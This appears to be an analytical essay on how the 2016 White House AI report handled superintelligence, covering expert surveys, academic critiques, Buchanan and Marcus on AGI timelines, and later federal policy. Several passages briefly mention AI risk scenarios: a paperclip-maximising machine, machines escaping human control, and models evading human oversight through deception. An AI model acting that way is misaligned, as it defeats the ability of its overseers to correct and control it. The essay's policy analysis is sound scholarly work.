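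The two sets of answers are compatible. A Fellow who saw a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have ticked "more than 25 years" as the most likely answer. Fellows who expected a catastrophe in 2050 or a harmless machine in 2500 would have ticked the same answer, so the responses to Etzioni's question could not be used to distinguish these views.

His figures also partly conflict with AAAI's statement to OSTP two months earlier that most researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence. Three-quarters of the AAAI Fellows who replied thought it would arrive eventually, so the statement is accurate only if it meant that most researchers did not expect it soon. Still, the 25 percent who answered "never" are good evidence that outright disbelief was common among senior researchers.

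Dafoe and Russell's evidence came from a more relevant question but a smaller sample. With 29 replies, "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. That is enough to refute the claim that experts saw no threat, but not enough to show how worried the field as a whole was.

They also rejected the inference that superintelligence "more than 25 years away" is "not a threat". By that reasoning, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Experts can also be badly wrong about how long a technology will take. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The climate argument holds without this example, which doesn't show that distant forecasts are usually wrong.

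Etzioni disagreed with them mainly about urgency. He told Inverse in an undated interview that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over a period of 50 to 100 years or more. In his answer to Dafoe and Russell on 2 November, he apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed with them that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and added that the White House report had allayed this concern "to some extent".

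Etzioni had some reason to be pleased, since the committee shared his view of the timing and put nearer problems first. But he had argued that superintelligence was too far away to count as a threat. The comparison with climate change is a strong reply to that argument, but a much weaker one to the committee's claim that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the long-term fears are justified.

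## How the 2016 position has been judged since

Scholars soon compared the White House report with other governments' plans, but explicit judgments of its superintelligence passage are hard to find. Felten wrote about the singularity again in 2018, but his posts discussed the idea itself rather than how the committee had handled it. Most later writing relates to the passage only indirectly. Some writers question the habit of sorting AI risks into near-term and long-term ones, and others record what later officials came to believe about general AI.

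### The first academic readings

In *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*, Cath, Wachter and colleagues compared the White House report with one that the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published a day later and a draft that a European Parliament committee had released in May 2016. They praised the American workshops, consultation and research plan, but concluded that all three reports lacked an "overarching political vision and long-term strategy".

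They wanted governments to decide what kind of society AI should serve and steer companies towards it. They left out superintelligence, which was not what they meant by "long-term". Their argument that AI is not a utility that governments need to regulate "only once it is mature" still applies to superintelligence. Obama, by contrast, had told *Wired* that officials should become more involved as a technology matured. They also saw few resources or staff for carrying out the recommendations after 2016. *Achieving a ‘Good AI Society’* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) restated the verdict on the 2016 reports.

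The British committee also thought that some of AI's largest effects might be decades away and that it was too soon for broad regulation. But it still wanted a standing commission on AI, with lawyers, philosophers and scientists among its members, to develop principles and encourage public debate. Huw Price had asked the White House for a standing body too, though with a more explicit focus on the long term.

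Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, ranked the risks much as the White House committee had. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), he wrote that AI posed no existential threat in "anything like the foreseeable future". He was unconvinced by a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips destroys the Earth while mining for materials, because he found it unlikely that a system could be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. But skill at reaching a goal doesn't give a machine a better goal. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player without considering whether winning is worthwhile.

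Calo's main reason was that officials who worry about an AI apocalypse have less time for biased risk scores, privacy and lost jobs. He also feared what the information scientist Solon Barocas called an "AI Policy Winter". He still thought even a remote chance of catastrophe might deserve some attention.

This reason conflicts with the committee's, which was that a worried government and an unworried one should do almost the same things. If that is true, taking the worry seriously diverts almost nothing from work on present risks. It diverts a lot only if the two agendas compete for people and money, and in that case the best policies differ. A sceptic can use either argument for putting present risks first, but each one weakens the other.

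### Near-term and long-term

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to reconcile the two camps six days before the White House report came out, arguing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people could address short-term and long-term threats from AI at the same time (Baum, 2016). In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the camps "presentists" and "futurists". He gave the 2016 White House workshops as an example of the divide, because many of the speakers had put short-term concerns first.

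Baum wanted both camps to unite around AI's effects on society. He suggested that they promote a sense of responsibility among AI researchers, support technical work such as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and develop policy together. Where an activity helps with both kinds of risk, he wrote, "either position yields the same prescriptions". This resembles the committee's same-policies claim but is much more modest, because Baum applied it to particular activities and accepted that some research would interest only one side. The committee applied its claim to nearly everything the federal government should do.

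He also explained how the capacity claim might work in practice. Laws about self-driving cars make legal scholars learn how AI works and create government jobs for people with technical backgrounds. Those people can then help with more advanced systems if they are still in government, but keeping them there has proved difficult. Buchanan and Collins (2025), who both served in the Biden administration, report in *The AI Grand Bargain* that it hired hundreds of AI experts and that many of them had since left or lost their jobs.

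In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh made the related argument that policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. They also argued that people working on present problems could learn from the forecasting done by people focused on the long term. If they are right, long-term concerns should have some effect on current policy. For example, if two privacy laws would work equally well today, a government has reason to prefer the one that would also help it supervise more powerful AI systems.

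The most direct criticism of the committee's vocabulary came from Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They observed that the White House report implicitly treats "long-term" concerns as concerns about AGI. In their view, the near-term and long-term labels mix up four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, and how distant, certain and extreme its effects are. The table applies their distinctions to the committee's text, with examples that don't fit the usual pattern.

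| Dimension | The committee's "long-term concerns" | An example that breaks the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Machines far beyond those of 2016 | A robot that cleans a house as well as a person would be a great advance but hardly a threat to humanity |
| Impacts | Decades away | Biased risk scores in today's courts could deepen inequality for generations |
| Certainty | "Speculative" | Next year's AI models are close at hand, but nobody knows exactly what they will do |
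| Extremity | Human extinction at worst | Obama's imagined program for launching nuclear missiles would not need general intelligence |

The committee called the risks of superintelligence both distant and speculative, but did not explain which description mattered more in its judgment that superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". A judgment based on distance expires as General AI gets closer, while one based on uncertainty could stand until somebody understands the danger better, even if General AI is only a year away. A third possible reason is that nobody could do useful work on the problem yet. Prunkl and Whittlestone find this doubt in the AI researcher Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, in which he asked how anyone could "productively worry" about a planet nobody had set foot on. Without knowing which reason mattered most, a later official would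 have struggled to tell when to reconsider.

The division between near-term and long-term AI also leaves out the years in between. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted more attention to effects five to ten years ahead, and Baum (2020), in *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society*, proposed that this middle period matters both to people focused on the near term and to those focused on the long term. The period proved important for the White House report, since ChatGPT appeared six years after it and President Biden's executive order on AI followed a year later. The committee mentioned the "near-to-medium term" only to limit its claim that the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified.

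*Bridging the gap*, a later paper on the same divide, borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a practical decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. This is probably a better model for cooperation than the claim that both sides' concerns call for the same policies. The two sides have to check that they both support each policy, and they can stop cooperating on one without giving up the rest.

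### Ben Buchanan and general AI

Holdren and Smith called General AI "very unlikely" before late 2036, but by 2025 some of the people who had advised presidents on AI had abandoned that 2016 forecast. Ben Buchanan served in the Biden White House from 2021 to 2025, most recently as special adviser on AI. In March 2025 he discussed general AI with Ezra Klein of the New York Times in a podcast episode titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports his view that transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade.

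Buchanan did not have a detailed programme to accompany this forecast. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, writes in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that Buchanan told Klein someone could consistently expect the technology soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. Marcus welcomed this as humility about timing. Klein replied that Buchanan may have been unsure about what to do, not about when it would be necessary. If so, an official can reject the committee's forecast and still not know which policies should change.

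Marcus saw "almost zero chance" of AGI within two to three years. He listed abilities he had already found missing in 2001, such as applying an abstract rule reliably to unfamiliar cases. Some of his argument now looks weak. He thought AI was a very long way from the originality of top scientists, but within months Google's AlphaEvolve had found a better way to multiply matrices, a central operation in training AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said nobody had expected this result. Marcus's AGI forecast runs until early 2028 and could still be right.

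He also objected that policies such as limits on chip exports rest "almost entirely" on the assumption that AGI is near. Buchanan disagrees. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan says these controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", because the same chips are useful for nuclear weapons and code-breaking. He now advises Anthropic and other companies, so he has an interest in the subject, but his argument can be assessed without trusting him. The committee argued similarly that a policy can be right whether or not the larger prediction comes true.

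His account of how the controls came about gives the committee's position less support. A small group of officials arrived in 2021 convinced that AI would become very powerful and that computing power was the key to it, and they spent more than a year persuading the rest of the government. Officials could have justified the controls without that conviction, but the controls might not have been introduced in 2022 without people who held it. Even if the same-policies claim is right about what a government should do, a government that is not worried may never do it.

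Buchanan's group mainly wanted to keep America ahead of China, not to stop machines from escaping human control. Other officials who took AGI seriously drew similar conclusions. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* says that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, believe AGI is "right around the corner" and want to slow China down by denying it chips. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* accuses both administrations of acting as "chief enabler" of American companies in a race to AGI, and argues that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm AI already does. If the 2016 White House had expected General AI, it might therefore have tried to build it sooner.

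In a 2026 essay, Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the future they think most likely and then test their policies against more dangerous futures, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university. The White House committee could have done this in 2016 without changing its forecast.

### What later official texts changed

Federal documents began to describe loss of control in more practical terms after ChatGPT's release. Biden's executive order of October 2023 was meant to cover powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious risks, such as by permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The order changed policy by requiring companies to report on their models, until Trump revoked it.

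In 2016 the committee treated machines that build better machines as something "some predict". Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 went further, directing the AI Safety Institute to seek companies' cooperation in voluntary tests for an early version of such machines. The tests would check whether the companies' models could "automate development and deployment of other models" with dangerous abilities. In late 2025 Buchanan and Collins wrote that Trump had not repealed the memorandum but had made little progress on many of its provisions.

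In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress used the term "artificial general intelligence" and required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. This made studying General AI a legal duty, but only for one department. The bill from Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence would change far more, but it is not law.

The Trump administration released the most recent White House plan, a national AI policy framework, in March 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, it focused on overriding state regulations. State lawmakers had introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 alone, some of them requiring safety tests. Federal language about advanced AI has changed more since 2016 than federal policy on controlling it, because the firmest requirement is gone and most of what remains is study or voluntary testing.

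### Whether the judgment was sound for its time

The committee's defenders can point to how little evidence there was in 2016. Buchanan says he took up AI around 2014 or 2015 because it intrigued him, without knowing exactly where it was heading. He became convinced between 2018 and 2020, when researchers showed that AI systems improved predictably with more computing power. Even in 2021 he held ideas about AI that he thought sound but "couldn't prove to anyone". Since one of the government's most committed believers could not yet prove these ideas, it would be harsh to blame the committee for missing them in 2016.

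The people most worried about superintelligence were not asking for much more than the report offered. MIRI was pleased with it, and Bostrom's institute had advised against regulation. The committee's ordering of risks still had support in 2025, when Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* advised policymakers to spend "the bulk of their time and energy" on more urgent AI risks, and to develop protective measures as systems approached general intelligence.

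The lack of strong evidence in 2016 is a good defence of the decision not to regulate then. It is a less convincing defence of the committee's position on research into controlling powerful AI, because that research takes a long time and Soares had already described it in some detail. It also doesn't explain why the committee was so sure that General AI was at least decades away.

### What the delay may have cost

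The case against the committee is mainly about expertise. In 2017 Calo warned that the government lacked the technical knowledge to manage a society so dependent on technology, and that without its own experts it would have to trust companies or do nothing. According to Buchanan, the large hiring effort came in 2023 and 2024 and brought in probably more than a thousand people. Even afterwards, Buchanan and Collins wrote that officials would have to make historic decisions on very tight timelines about a technology of which the government "knows worryingly little".

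The evidence that convinced Buchanan arrived between 2018 and 2020, and the hiring began in 2023. If a permanent team of experts had recognised that evidence and persuaded the president at once, the government might have started three to five years earlier. This is a rough upper limit, because governments seldom act at once. The chip controls took until October 2022, although Buchanan and others had worked out much of the theory by 2020.

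Safety research could have started earlier still, since it didn't depend on this evidence. The Future of Life Institute's request of about $55 million a year would have totaled about $330 million over the six budget years from 2017 to 2022. Some of the research the government did fund probably helped with safety, so the real shortfall was smaller. Nobody knows how much the unfunded research would have discovered.

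The judgment on page 8 probably caused only a small part of this delay. The committee also recommended more technical staff and more long-term research. The administration left office three months after the report, and its successors were free to ignore its work. A stronger passage about superintelligence might have had no more effect on them than the recommendations did.

### Three separate charges

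Critics of the 2016 position could argue that the committee made a wrong forecast, chose the wrong priority or failed to revisit the question. Each charge needs different evidence.

The committee's forecast that General AI would not arrive for "at least decades" is still unresolved. If General AI arrives before 2030, as Buchanan thought likely, the forecast will have been wrong. That alone would not show that the government had the wrong priorities in 2016, because an official who knew the date might still have begun with cybersecurity and technical hiring.

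To show that the priority was wrong, a critic has to name something the government should have done in 2016 at the expense of its other work. Funding safety research is a much better candidate than early regulation, which even most of the researchers worried about long-term risk opposed. The funding would have cost little and several groups had asked for it, but the committee set aside no money for it.

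The criticism that the committee failed to revisit the question could hold even if its 2016 position was right. The committee had expected General AI to take a long time, partly because each problem seemed to need its own methods and researchers saw no clear path to General AI. By 2020, single models could handle many language tasks, and researchers had found that more computing power reliably improved them. These developments weakened both reasons, so the question needed a new assessment, whatever it concluded.

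Later officials deserve most of the blame for any failure to reassess the committee's judgment on superintelligence, since they had evidence the committee lacked. But the committee asked only for updates on milestones, set no date for reviewing its judgment, and named no discovery that would require a review. Buchanan says America's lead over China in computing power buys time, and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". The same applies to the decades the committee expected to have.
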